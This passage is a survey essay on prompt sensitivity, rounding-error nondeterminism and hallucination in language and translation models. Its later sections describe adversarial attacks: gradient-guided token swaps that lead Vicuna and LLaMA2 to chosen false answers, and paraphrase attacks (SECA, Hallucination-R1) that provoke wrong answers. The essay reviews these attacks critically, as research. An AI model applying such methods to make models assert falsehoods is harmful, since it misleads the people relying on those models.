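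Prompt changes account for about half of the variance in most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, they account for more than half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models have reached a similar level on these tests and differ mainly in how well they handle altered prompts. On TruthfulQA, most of the variance came from the questions. Because the researchers ran each version only once, V_prompt, the variance attributed to prompt changes, also includes any random variation between runs. It is therefore an upper bound on the effect of the changes themselves.

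### How equivalent prompts drift apart inside a model

None of this explains why two versions of a question should lead to different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach the problem with calculus. Each layer of a language model represents the prompt by lists of numbers called hidden states, and the model predicts the next token from the last of these. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let p(h) be the probability of the correct next token. If the two states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

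log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

Here g is the gradient of log p, taken with respect to the hidden state instead of the pixels. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two lists cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the size of the difference is at most about

‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The length of the gradient limits how much log p can change, as the Lipschitz constant limited changes in the output earlier, but only near one input. If the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the two states are 10 apart, log p can shift by at most 0.5. A correct answer with a probability of 30% could then fall to 18% or rise to 49%.

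Liu and Chu measured both factors, the distance between equivalent prompts and the gradient, in 11 small models, the largest with four billion weights. They put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates that differed in wording but not in meaning. In the version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. By contrast, an image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10 moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models lack this clustering and instead push equivalent prompts apart.

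The contrast is weaker than it looks because Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's states to a length of 1 before comparing them, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the distance between them will grow even if they keep pointing in similar directions. Romanou and colleagues found that an embedding model, a network that represents texts as lists of numbers for comparison, gave original and altered questions an average similarity of 0.962 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Liu and Chu didn't test that network, so the result doesn't refute them, but it shows that how close two inputs appear depends on the measure used.

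A high upper bound also does not show that outputs actually change much, as Szegedy and colleagues noted for image classifiers. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their tangent approximation may introduce errors, and it should be least reliable where the two states are far apart.

There are two pieces of evidence that the bound matters. Within each family of models, a higher bound was associated with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity that uses only outputs. Forcing the hidden states of two prompts to be the same at a chosen layer also made the outputs less sensitive. This second result is less informative than it seems, because making the states identical removes much of what the later layers could use to tell the prompts apart.

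In Liu and Chu's analysis, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting slips such as missing spaces, then synonyms. They attribute this to the way a model splits text into tokens. A misspelled word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, whereas a synonym leaves the rest of the prompt's tokens unchanged. The order agrees with the *Brittlebench* results, in which most models lost far more accuracy to word-level changes than to paraphrases.

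Liu and Chu also found that in most of their models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's logit than the question did. The template may still not decide the answer, because raising the logits of all four options by the same amount would not change the model's choice.

### Irrelevant words and unusual style

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer changes when one irrelevant word is added after the question. The researchers took 300 questions from each of three tests and added polite words such as "please", random words such as "banana", or insults ranging from "silly" to strong profanity. They rated the insults with Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. Seven models answered every version with greedy decoding.

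Random words reduced accuracy in all seven models, although the drop in the smallest model could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell from 59% to 46% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65% to 60% in GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. Polite words lowered accuracy in five models, though not always significantly, and did not significantly improve it in any.

The results for rude words are less clear. Four of the seven models did worse as the insults grew stronger, and Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that toxicity adds to an existing sensitivity. But rudeness seems to matter less than the presence of a word that doesn't belong, because in six of the seven models a random word lowered accuracy more than the strongest profanity did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 47% after profanity and 46% after random words. In a regression over all the results, the estimated effect of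 a one-unit rise in toxicity was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

These numbers also come from an artificial setting. Shimgekar and colleagues allowed each model only one token for its answer, even on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that normally take several steps. Several models were right less than 30% of the time even without an added word, so many of their answers may have been close to guesses. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The one-token results probably overstate how much a rude or careless message would affect an ordinary chatbot conversation.

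To trace how a model's answers depended on its internal features, the researchers replaced parts of three small models with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer's computation using features that are easier to interpret. For every version of a question, they recorded how active each feature was and how much it influenced the answer. They called the quarter of features whose activity varied least across versions "core" and the quarter whose activity varied most "variant".

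On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the variant features became 108% more active after a polite word, 155% after a random word and 163% after strong profanity. Their influence on the answer rose by 17%, 55% and 70% respectively. The core features became 32% to 42% less active, but the decrease was significant only for the stronger insults. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the extra word shifts the computation away from stable reasoning towards features sensitive to wording.

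Part of this result follows from how Shimgekar and colleagues chose the features. A feature that responds to the word "banana" will be inactive in the original prompt and active when the word is added, so it will count as variant by definition. In their examples, the most active feature often did correspond to the added word. The rise in activity may therefore show little more than that the model detected the word. The rise in influence is better evidence, since they did not use influence to select the features, but it was less consistent. On MMLU, the influence of variant features fell when they added random words or mild insults.

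*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares the treatments that language models and clinicians recommend for the same case descriptions when the patient's gender, the writing style or the text format is changed. With the clinical content unchanged, changes in gender and style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'.

The comparison with people gives a standard for how much variation is normal, but a changed recommendation is not necessarily wrong. The dataset's creators note that a change in style can hide or play down clinical information, which might make a different recommendation reasonable. A patient may also have more than one acceptable treatment.

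### An invented detail

A model should ignore a typo in a prompt but point out an invented detail, such as the third Nobel Prize in the question about Marie Curie.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted fabricated details in descriptions of medical cases and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on one. For example, if a description mentioned a blood test that doesn't exist, a model that interpreted the result would count as hallucinating.

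When a case description contained a planted falsehood, the models accepted it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompting method. Adding instructions meant to prevent the error reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best performer, improved from 53% to 23%. Shorter case descriptions produced slightly more hallucinations. The models are now old, and the rates don't measure how often a model would invent something about an accurate case.

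Changing the temperature made no significant difference. If the models had accepted the invented detail only through unlucky sampling, lowering the temperature should have helped. The result suggests instead that accepting the detail was often the most probable response. Such an error could well be stable, recurring on every run.

A model has to react to an invented detail to reject it, so reducing its sensitivity to all small input changes could make this type of hallucination worse, while making answers to misspelled questions more reliable. The improvement from the added instructions also depends on sensitivity, since the model has to change its answer when a few sentences of the prompt change.

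### Rounding error

The output can also change when the prompt stays the same. Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 1,000.8 to 1,001.

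A language model computes billions of such sums. The graphics processors that run it split each long sum into parts, work on them simultaneously, and can combine them in a different order from run to run. Real hardware typically keeps about seven digits instead of four, so the discrepancies are tiny, but they may grow as they pass through dozens of layers.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, tested how Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B respond to tiny input changes. They took prompts from TruthfulQA and from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They changed the numbers that represent each prompt inside the model in extremely small steps, leaving the text itself unchanged, and recorded the final hidden state after each step. To measure instability, they divided the distance this state moved by the size of the step, the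 same kind of ratio that appears in the definition of the Lipschitz constant.

The median instability was 0.0 for both models on both sets of prompts. Most steps were so small that rounding erased them, so the output stayed exactly the same over long stretches. In rare cases, a step survived the rounding in the early layers, the later layers amplified it, and the output jumped. Islam and colleagues call this an avalanche effect.

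The median instability was zero, but the mean was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. The mean is large because instability divides the change in the final state by the size of the step, which is tiny. For example, if 99 of 100 steps of size 10⁻¹⁰ change nothing and the other moves the final state by 0.0001, the ratio for that step is a million and the mean over all 100 is 10,000. The jumps were small in absolute terms, and the furthest that the final state drifted over a whole series of steps was between 0.0001 and 0.015, depending on the model and the prompts.

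The models' choice of next token was also stable on these prompts. The logit margin averaged between 0.54 and 0.98. In three of the four combinations of model and prompts, the lowest margin during the series matched the average to four decimal places, and in the fourth it was about 0.03 lower. A drop of that size would not overturn even the 0.1 margin in the earlier example with two drugs.

When the top two tokens are nearly tied, however, tiny changes to a model's internal representation can change which one ranks first. Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", for which the top token normally has a clear lead, and altered its internal representation until the top two tokens had nearly equal logits. They then tested about 40,000 points on a grid around that representation, with neighbouring points 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and recorded which token had the highest logit at each.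 The top token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs, and the grid was split into around 800 separate patches. A single straight boundary across the same grid would separate fewer than 1% of neighbouring pairs.

Islam and colleagues constructed a case in which two tokens were almost exactly tied. Their experiment shows what rounding can do in that case, but does not measure how often such near-ties occur in ordinary text. A real prompt to complete the sentence about France would be far from a near-tie.

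They suggest that rounding error explains many of the failures in systems where several language models work together, but they tested no such systems. They cite earlier reports that one such system failed to converge on 23% of tasks and another gave results that could not be reproduced on 31%. A group of models could fail to agree for many other reasons.

When Islam and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with number formats that keep fewer or more digits, the plateaus and jumps remained but appeared at different scales. With more digits, a change has to be smaller before rounding erases it.

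### From one token to a whole text

A single token is rarely at risk, but a long answer gives the model many chances to diverge. Let q be the chance that rounding flips any given token, and assume that it is the same for every token and that flips are independent. The chance that two runs of the same prompt produce different texts of n tokens is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q, the chance of diverging at each token, is 0.1%, the chance that an answer diverges is about 10% for 100 tokens, 39% for 500 tokens (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and 86% for 2,000 tokens.

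The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the real risk is not spread evenly. Most tokens have a wide margin and will practically never flip, but a few are near-ties. The total risk can still be much the same. If a 500-token answer contains five near-ties and each has a 10% chance of flipping, the chance that the answer diverges is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The risk depends on how many near-ties a text contains, and longer texts usually contain more.

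Once rounding error changes one token, the two runs have different inputs, because the model predicts each later token from the text so far. If one run begins a sentence with "Although" and the other with "Because", the rest of their answers may be quite different. The model's ordinary sensitivity to its prompt determines how far apart they end up.

Several measurements confirm that identical prompts can give different results at a temperature of zero, which should in theory amount to greedy decoding. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) used that setting with a fixed seed and the same hardware, inputs and configuration. On a set of 100 college mathematics questions, it reports the accuracy of 20 identical runs as a spread around a median, whereas a fully deterministic system would have the same accuracy every time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) also repeats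 multiple-choice questions, whose single-letter answers can be compared without ambiguity.

The effect is larger in conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models remained highly unreliable at a temperature of zero when a task was spread over several turns, and attributed this to small differences that compound over tokens and turns. If each token again had a 0.1% chance of differing, two conversations with ten 500-token replies each would be identical less than 1% of the time. Once the replies differ, the user's messages may differ too.

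According to the same paper, Google describes its models' outputs as mostly deterministic at this setting, OpenAI recommends setting a seed to reduce the variation, and Anthropic recommends running a prompt several times and comparing the answers.

### Changed answers and false answers

A model can change its answer without making an error, since two runs can word a correct answer differently or give different answers that are both acceptable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements, three times with the same prompt. The success rate was close to 96% every time. For 33 of the requirements, GPT-5 produced the same number of valid test cases in all three runs, though not necessarily the same ones. Ordinary random sampling could also have contributed to the differences between runs, because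 GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

Similar accuracy scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under one wording and 78 under another. It may have lost two correct answers and changed nothing else, or it may have lost 12 and gained 10. The number of false answers rises from 20 to 22 in both cases, but the second involves 22 changes instead of two. Another model might give the same 20 false answers under every wording and on every run. It would show no prompt sensitivity on this test, but it would be wrong almost as often.

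## The view that hallucination is a form of instability

An image classifier outputs a wrong label when a small change pushes an input across a decision boundary. On the instability view, a hallucination is the same kind of error in a network that outputs text. A language model chooses each token to fit the ones before it, so the text stays fluent even when a small change has pushed the model towards a false answer. The reader therefore gets no sign that a slightly different prompt would have led to a different answer.

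If this view is right, small changes to a prompt that a model answers correctly should sometimes produce a falsehood, and a prompt that produces a falsehood should usually have close variants that don't. Most experiments have tested the first prediction. This research began with machine translation, where hallucinations on ordinary text are rare, so researchers provoked them by making small changes to the input.

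### One extra word in a translation

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) give an example from an English–Chinese translation network in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. The network correctly translated a passage about how Republicans Abroad would have no delegates at a party convention. Software then deleted a few letters, so that the passage began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election". Given this version, the network produced a sentence about the right of administrators to keep or delete comments.

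Researchers at Google had described such failures five years earlier. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found a way to produce them on demand. (Later papers usually cite this work under the name of another of its authors, Katherine Lee.) Their method was to insert a single token into the source sentence. *Hallucination*, a set of online study notes on the paper, describes the test, which has four steps:

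1. Translate a German sentence into English and compare the result with a human translation. Discard the sentence if the score is 0.09 or lower.
2. Insert one token at the beginning, at the end, in the second-to-last position or somewhere in the middle. The token is a punctuation mark or comes from lists of common, rare and middling tokens.
3. Translate the altered sentence.
4. Compare the new translation with the network's first one. Count a hallucination if the score is 0.01 or lower.

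The score is a version of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts. This version counts shared words and, with slightly less weight, shared pairs of words. A score near zero means the two translations have almost no words in common.

With greedy decoding, the researchers could make the network hallucinate on 73% of the sentences in a standard German–English test set, but they tried many insertions on each sentence. If every insertion had a 0.1% chance of causing a hallucination, 1,000 insertions would cause one on about 63% of sentences. The 73% is therefore the share of sentences where at least one inserted token caused a hallucination. A user who added one stray word to a sentence would see hallucinations far less often.

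The rule also measures how much the translation changes, not whether it is accurate, since the fourth step compares one machine translation with another. The first step discards sentences that the network mistranslates even when the input is unaltered. The test can therefore find only hallucinations caused by input changes, so it cannot show what share of all hallucinations have this cause.

The rate fell to 48% when the same network used beam search, which follows several candidate translations at once and picks the one with the best overall score. Some of the fragility must therefore come from choosing tokens one at a time, where a single bad choice near the start can spoil the rest of the translation.

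### The suspected decoder

In translation networks of this kind, an encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder writes the translation word by word, using a mechanism called attention to decide which source words to draw on. Agarwal and colleagues studied a recurrent decoder, which keeps a running state and updates it after every word. Small differences can grow in such a system, and one that grows by 30% per word is 190 times as large after 20 words.

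Agarwal and colleagues found signatures of hallucination in the attention and in measures of the decoder's stability. They then tried to fix the decoder by tying its starting state to the encoder's last step and, separately, by replacing its recurrent cells with a type that cannot produce chaos, the runaway growth of small differences. If chaos were the cause, the chaos-free network should have hallucinated less, but according to *Hallucination* it hallucinated significantly more. The new cells may have made the network worse in some other way, so this result doesn't rule out the decoder as the cause. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, call these experiments inconclusive.

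Changing the training data worked better. Agarwal and colleagues doubled the training set by adding a perturbed copy of every sentence, which significantly reduced hallucinations. The reduction was largest when the perturbations used the same kinds of token and the same positions as in training.

They also tested a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer has no running state and uses its earlier output directly, but it still hallucinated on about 15% of sentences, so a recurrent decoder cannot be the whole explanation. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) instead links hallucination to faults in the encoder, especially in the numbers that represent each input word, and to the attention between the encoder and decoder.

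Xu and colleagues studied hallucinated translations using a method that divides the credit for each output token among the source words and the translation so far, with shares that add up to 1. In good translations, the source words that received credit changed as the network moved through the sentence, while in hallucinated ones the credit stayed on much the same few words throughout, mostly near the beginning of the source.

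A network can therefore be both too sensitive and too insensitive in the same translation. One extra token changes the whole translation, and afterwards most of the real source words have little effect. "Unstable" describes only the moment when the translation goes wrong. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that a two-language network largely ignored the source while hallucinating. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that the source's total share of the credit was, if anything, slightly higher than usual. The findings may differ because one experiment provoked hallucinations by altering the start of the translation and the other by altering the source.

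### Sentences learned by heart

One extra word can badly disrupt some translations but not others. Raunak and colleagues proposed that the fragile sentences are the ones the network has memorised. They drew on work by Vitaly Feldman, who argued that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a network has to memorise some of them to perform well.

To measure memorisation, they trained ten Transformers, each on a random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a German–English set of 160,000. Any one pair was therefore in the training data of about six of the networks. For a pair i,

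memorisation(i) = average score on i of networks trained with i − average score on i of networks trained without i.

A value near 0 means the networks translate the sentence equally well whether or not they were trained on it, and a value near 1 means only the networks trained on it can translate it. One of the highest values, 0.94, belonged to "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the training data translate as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Other highly memorised sentences include a line of arithmetic and a list of rules about adding odd and even numbers.

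Raunak and colleagues took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones from the rest of the training data. They added 30 common tokens, one at a time, to the beginning of each sentence and applied a version of the 2018 test. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, compared with 1 of the random sentences.

The size of the gap depends on the translation score used to measure memorisation. The counts of 51 and 1 come from a score based on overlapping strings of characters. With BLEU the counts were 42 and 2, and with exact matching they were 8 and 4. Raunak and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the coarser scores.

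Most insertions did not cause a hallucination, even in the memorised sentences. Testing 30 tokens on each of 100 sentences gave 3,000 attempts, of which 431, or about 14%, caused a hallucination. For sentences that failed at least once, about 8 of the 30 tokens caused a failure.

The result fits the instability view. If a network translates a sentence well only because it has memorized that sentence, and its general rules would give a bad translation, then its output must change quickly between that sentence and the unfamiliar ones around it. Fragile inputs would be isolated points that the network has learned one by one, surrounded by inputs that it handles badly.

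The result can also be explained without instability. Adding a word turns a sentence that the network has seen into one that it hasn't, and a high memorisation value means, by definition, that networks which haven't seen a sentence translate it badly. The extra word may remove the benefit of memorisation, so that the network does as badly as one that never saw the original sentence. To separate the two explanations, one would compare memorised sentences with unseen sentences that are just as hard. The random sentences are probably too easy for this.

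Unfamiliar words have a similar effect. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a test on 200 sentences that a network translated well. Inserting a marker for an unknown word damaged the translations much more than inserting the common Romanian word "e" in the same places. The marker did the most damage when it came early in the sentence.

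### Larger translation systems

All of these networks were small and translated between two languages. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, ran the test on much larger systems. They used three versions of M2M, a translation model for 100 languages; SMaLL100, a compressed version of M2M; and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The models translated Wikipedia text from English into 31 languages. The perturbations were misspellings, capitalisation errors and common tokens inserted at the beginning.

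The table gives the average percentage of translations that became hallucinations, for languages with little, moderate and plentiful training text.

| Model | Little text (7 languages) | Moderate text (19) | Plentiful text (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100, 330 million weights | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| M2M, 418 million | 0.261 | 0.140 | 0 |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0 |
| M2M, 12 billion | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0 |
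| ChatGPT | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0 |

These rates are hundreds of times lower than the 73% reported in 2018, though the two tests differ. Guerreiro and colleagues considered only sentences that every model translated acceptably, and of those, only the fifth translated best on average. Still, the effect had almost disappeared for languages with plentiful training text, and in the M2M family fragility occurred mostly where training text was scarce. The largest M2M model had the highest rate for those low-resource languages, so size alone did not remove the effect. Translating the original sentence especially well gave almost no protection either.

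ChatGPT's figures need separate treatment because Guerreiro and colleagues ran it with its default settings, which include random sampling. A translation of the misspelled text could therefore differ from the first one because of the random seed rather than the misspelling. The researchers found that the vast majority of ChatGPT's hallucinations went away when they sampled again, and suggest that these may result from "bad luck". Such errors are unstable, but the perturbation may have had little to do with them.

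### False answers as adversarial examples

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) make the boldest version of this argument in *LLM Lies*, proposing that hallucination may be "another view of adversarial examples" and a basic property of language models. Their full title echoes that of an earlier paper by Ilyas and colleagues, who traced adversarial examples in images to useful patterns in the data.

They support the claim with a theorem about attention, which in a Transformer combines information from all the tokens in a prompt. Let eⱼ be the embedding of token j, the list of numbers that represents it. In a simplified attention block, the output at position i is

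oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W eⱼ,

where W is a table of weights and the numbers Aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 over j. The output is therefore a weighted average. The theorem states that by adding suitable changes δⱼ to the embeddings, one can get arbitrary output from the block. Yao and colleagues conclude that one can get any response from a language model in this way.

The proof picks a target token with embedding e* and sets δⱼ = e* − eⱼ. Every embedding then becomes eⱼ + (e* − eⱼ) = e*, and

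oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W e* = W e*,

because an average of identical values is that value.

The algebra is correct, but the construction in effect replaces the whole prompt, "What is the capital of France?", with "London" repeated to the same length, and then finds "London" in the output. An adversarial perturbation is by definition limited in size, but the theorem sets no limit on the change. If embeddings had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, each δⱼ would have a length of about 1.41, which is larger than the embedding it altered.

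A theorem that doesn't limit the size of the input change can also hold for very stable functions. The function f(x) = 0.001x has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.001, yet its output can reach any value if x can change by any amount. The proof shows that someone with full control of the input can steer an attention block, but not that a small change is enough, which the instability view requires. The proof also covers only one block, while a real model stacks dozens of them with other components in between.

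Yao and colleagues tested the idea on a full model, Vicuna-7B. By altering the embeddings of a random prompt, they could make the model output any one of 99.86% of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The procedure they describe again sets no limit on the size of the alterations.

Their attack on real prompts gives better evidence, because it has to use actual tokens. They began with simple questions that the model answered correctly and wrote a false answer to each, such as that Donald Trump won the 2020 US election. They then used the gradient to estimate how much each possible token swap would raise the probability of the false answer. The attack tried a random sample of the most promising swaps, kept the best one and repeated. One version limited the number of tokens it could replace, as a rough way of preserving the meaning. Another started from random tokens and produced prompts that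 are nonsense to a person.

When the attack altered real questions, it produced the chosen false answer 92.31% of the time in Vicuna-7B and 53.85% of the time in Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat. Nonsense prompts succeeded 80.77% of the time in Vicuna and 30.77% in LLaMA2. Lengthening the nonsense prompts from 10 to 30 tokens raised the rate for LLaMA2 from 23.08% to 65.38%.

The six percentages correspond to 24, 14, 21, 8, 6 and 17 successes out of 26, which suggests that the test used only 26 questions. With so few questions, the 53.85% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Both models are small and date from 2023, and the attack needs access to a model's weights.

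The altered questions also often contain a hint at the wrong answer. When "Barry" was added to the question about who founded Apple, the model answered "Barry Diller". With "Napole" added to a question about the sixteenth US president, it answered Napoleon, and with "NY" added to another question, it named New York as the capital of the United States. A person would notice these fragments at once and might wonder why they were there. They are more like the false details that Omar and colleagues planted in medical cases than like typos.

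In two of the listed responses, the Llama model stated the false answer and then corrected it. After attributing *Romeo and Juliet* to Charles Dickens, for example, it added that Shakespeare had written the play. The attack changed the beginning of the answer without removing the fact from the model.

Yao and colleagues found that adversarial prompts often cause a model to spread its probability for the first token of the answer over many options, which gives that token high entropy. Refusing to answer whenever this entropy exceeded 1.6 blocked 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the nonsense prompts, but none of the original questions.

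### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Later attacks avoid this work's weakest point by using fluent rewordings. *SECA* (2025) describes an attack on multiple-choice questions in which one language model is instructed to rephrase each question without changing its meaning or correct answer. The goal is a wording that makes another model choose a particular wrong option. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies meaning-preserving attacks to intrinsic hallucinations, in which the output contradicts a text the user supplied.

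*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 247 TruthfulQA questions correctly (about 31%). When each of these questions was paraphrased once, the model got 136 wrong (55%). With five paraphrases of each, at least one led to a wrong answer on 215 questions (87%). For two Qwen models, the corresponding shares were 46% and 48% with one paraphrase, and 86% and 87% with five.

Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy on the paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, which GPT-4o wrote without trying to cause errors. Part of the difference from *Hallucination-R1* comes from scoring. *Brittlebench* measured net accuracy, whereas *Hallucination-R1* counted only failures on questions that a model had first answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky, and a model can get those questions wrong on any second attempt. The training of *Hallucination-R1*'s paraphrasing model also matters.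 After only the first training stage, it caused failures on 39% of Llama's questions, compared with 55% after full training.

*Hallucination-R1* reports a consistency score of 87.46% for the paraphrases, which suggests that about one in eight changed the meaning. Even if all of those had caused failures, about 105 of Llama's 136 failures would have come from faithful paraphrases. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 support the first prediction of the instability view much better than the 2023 attack did, because their prompts look like questions a person could ask.

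### Falsehoods that nobody provoked

The main objection to all of this evidence is that provoking a falsehood does not show how unprovoked falsehoods arise. Models also make many errors without being provoked. The TruthfulQA figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B got about 543 of 790 questions wrong in their original wording. A single adversarial paraphrase added at most 136 errors.

Results for translation are similar. Guerreiro and colleagues also measured hallucinations on unaltered sentences, using different detectors. When translating between English and languages with little training text, the M2M models hallucinated on 11% to 15% of sentences on average. Under perturbation, the rates for such languages were below 0.3%. The two tests covered different sentences, and the perturbation test left out the badly translated ones, but with a gap this wide, the results don't suggest that small input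 changes account for most of these failures.

Defenders of the view can reply that provoked and unprovoked hallucinations look alike inside the network. Xu and colleagues trained a detector using only hallucinations they had provoked with misspellings, capital letters and inserted tokens. The detector had fewer than 400 parameters and used nine measurements of how the source words' contributions were distributed and how little that distribution changed during the translation.

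They then tested the detector on translations of unaltered TED talks and European Union laws, in which bilingual annotators had marked the hallucinations. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random hallucination above a random non-hallucinated translation, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 96.5% for English to Chinese and 91.4% for German to English. Without the measurements of how little the credit moved, the scores fell to 80.0% and 76.6%. The network's own probability for its translation scored 49.8% and 37.7%.

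This is good evidence of a shared symptom, but not of a shared cause. A translation unrelated to its source will tend to show abnormal use of the source, whatever the cause. The detector also missed some hallucinations in which the network had mistranslated a long stretch of rare words. Xu and colleagues studied only translations that were largely detached from the source, so their result doesn't cover a common kind of chatbot error, in which an otherwise sound answer contains one wrong name or date. Raunak and colleagues tied provoked hallucinations to memorisation, but explained unprovoked ones by mismatched sentence pairs in the training data.

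The second prediction would test the view more directly because it concerns natural errors. If instability caused such an error, small changes to the prompt should often repair it. ChatGPT's translation errors mostly went away on a second try, which is compatible with this prediction, though this is variation between samples, not between prompts.

Some of the M2M hallucinations showed the opposite pattern. Guerreiro and colleagues found the same toxic phrases recurring across different source sentences and models of different sizes. They also found exact matches for these phrases among the translations in the web text from which the developers had built the training data. A network that gives the same false output for many different inputs is not sensitive enough to the source text.

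## The view that accuracy beyond the data causes both problems

Anders Hansen, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, and his co-authors argue that instability and hallucination share a cause. A system that has to answer more precisely than its input allows can fill in what the input leaves out, possibly with invented details. It can also base much of its answer on tiny differences in the input, which makes it unstable. They first worked this out for medical images, where one can calculate how much information the input lacks.

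### Images from too few measurements

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner does not record an image pixel by pixel. It measures the image's frequencies. The low ones carry the broad shapes and the high ones carry the fine detail. Measuring all of them takes a long time, so scanners often measure only some, and software reconstructs the image. Let x be the image, a list of N pixel values. The scanner supplies m measurements

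y = Ax,

where A is a table of numbers that describes the scanner, and the software has to work back from y to x. If m is smaller than N, many different images fit the same measurements.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures their sum. If the sum is 10, the image could be (5, 5), (9, 1) or any other pair with that sum. The difference between (9, 1) and (5, 5) is (4, −4), which adds up to zero, so the scanner cannot detect it. The set of undetectable differences is the kernel of A. An MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 values. If the scanner takes a quarter as many measurements, the kernel has 49,152 dimensions.

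The software therefore needs an assumption about what images look like. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* notes that this is true even if the measurements contain no noise. Classical methods assume that a few numbers can describe the image, for example because it consists mostly of even patches with sharp edges. A neural network learns its assumption from pairs of images and measurements. *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* defines hallucinations as artefacts that come from the learned part of the software and not from the measured data.

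In the two-pixel example, a network trained on many images with a bright left pixel might return (9, 1) for a sum of 10. This answer matches the measurement exactly but may still be wrong. The network need not be unstable, since it could return (9.01, 1) for a sum of 10.01.

### Tests on six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs images from X-rays. Hansen was one of the researchers, and the journal PNAS published the study in 2020. They ran three tests:

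- They ran an adversarial search for the tiny change to the image that altered the reconstruction most.
- They added small but clearly visible details, such as the symbols from playing cards and the letters "CAN U SEE IT", to find out whether a network would preserve something the size of a small tumour.
- They changed the number of measurements, because more measurements should give a better image.

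One network, Deep MRI, reconstructed heart scans from a third of the usual measurements. Changes invisible to the eye made it produce false structures that a doctor could not easily dismiss as errors. But it preserved the added letters and symbols very well, although its training images contained none. A CT network called Ell 50, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all the added details. AUTOMAP, an MRI network, initially preserved a small heart symbol in a brain scan, but the symbol faded and then disappeared as the researchers increased the size of a tiny change to the measurements. In general, networks that were highly stable in one of the first two tests tended to be highly unstable in the other.

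In the third test, extra measurements lowered the quality of three networks' images, made no difference to a fourth's, and improved only Deep MRI's. AUTOMAP could not be tested this way because it accepts only a fixed number of measurements.

Antun and colleagues also ran classical methods on the altered data, and these reconstructed the images without the artefacts. They find the networks' instability paradoxical because a reconstruction, unlike a classifier's label, can change smoothly with the measurements, and accurate methods with this property already exist. They acknowledge that the artefacts might prove infrequent in large statistical tests.

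### The price of fine detail

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, explain the instability with a short piece of mathematics. Let x be a scan of a healthy brain and x′ the same scan with a small tumour, and suppose that a network Ψ recovers both with an error of at most η. The distance from x to x′ cannot exceed the length of a detour through the two reconstructions, so

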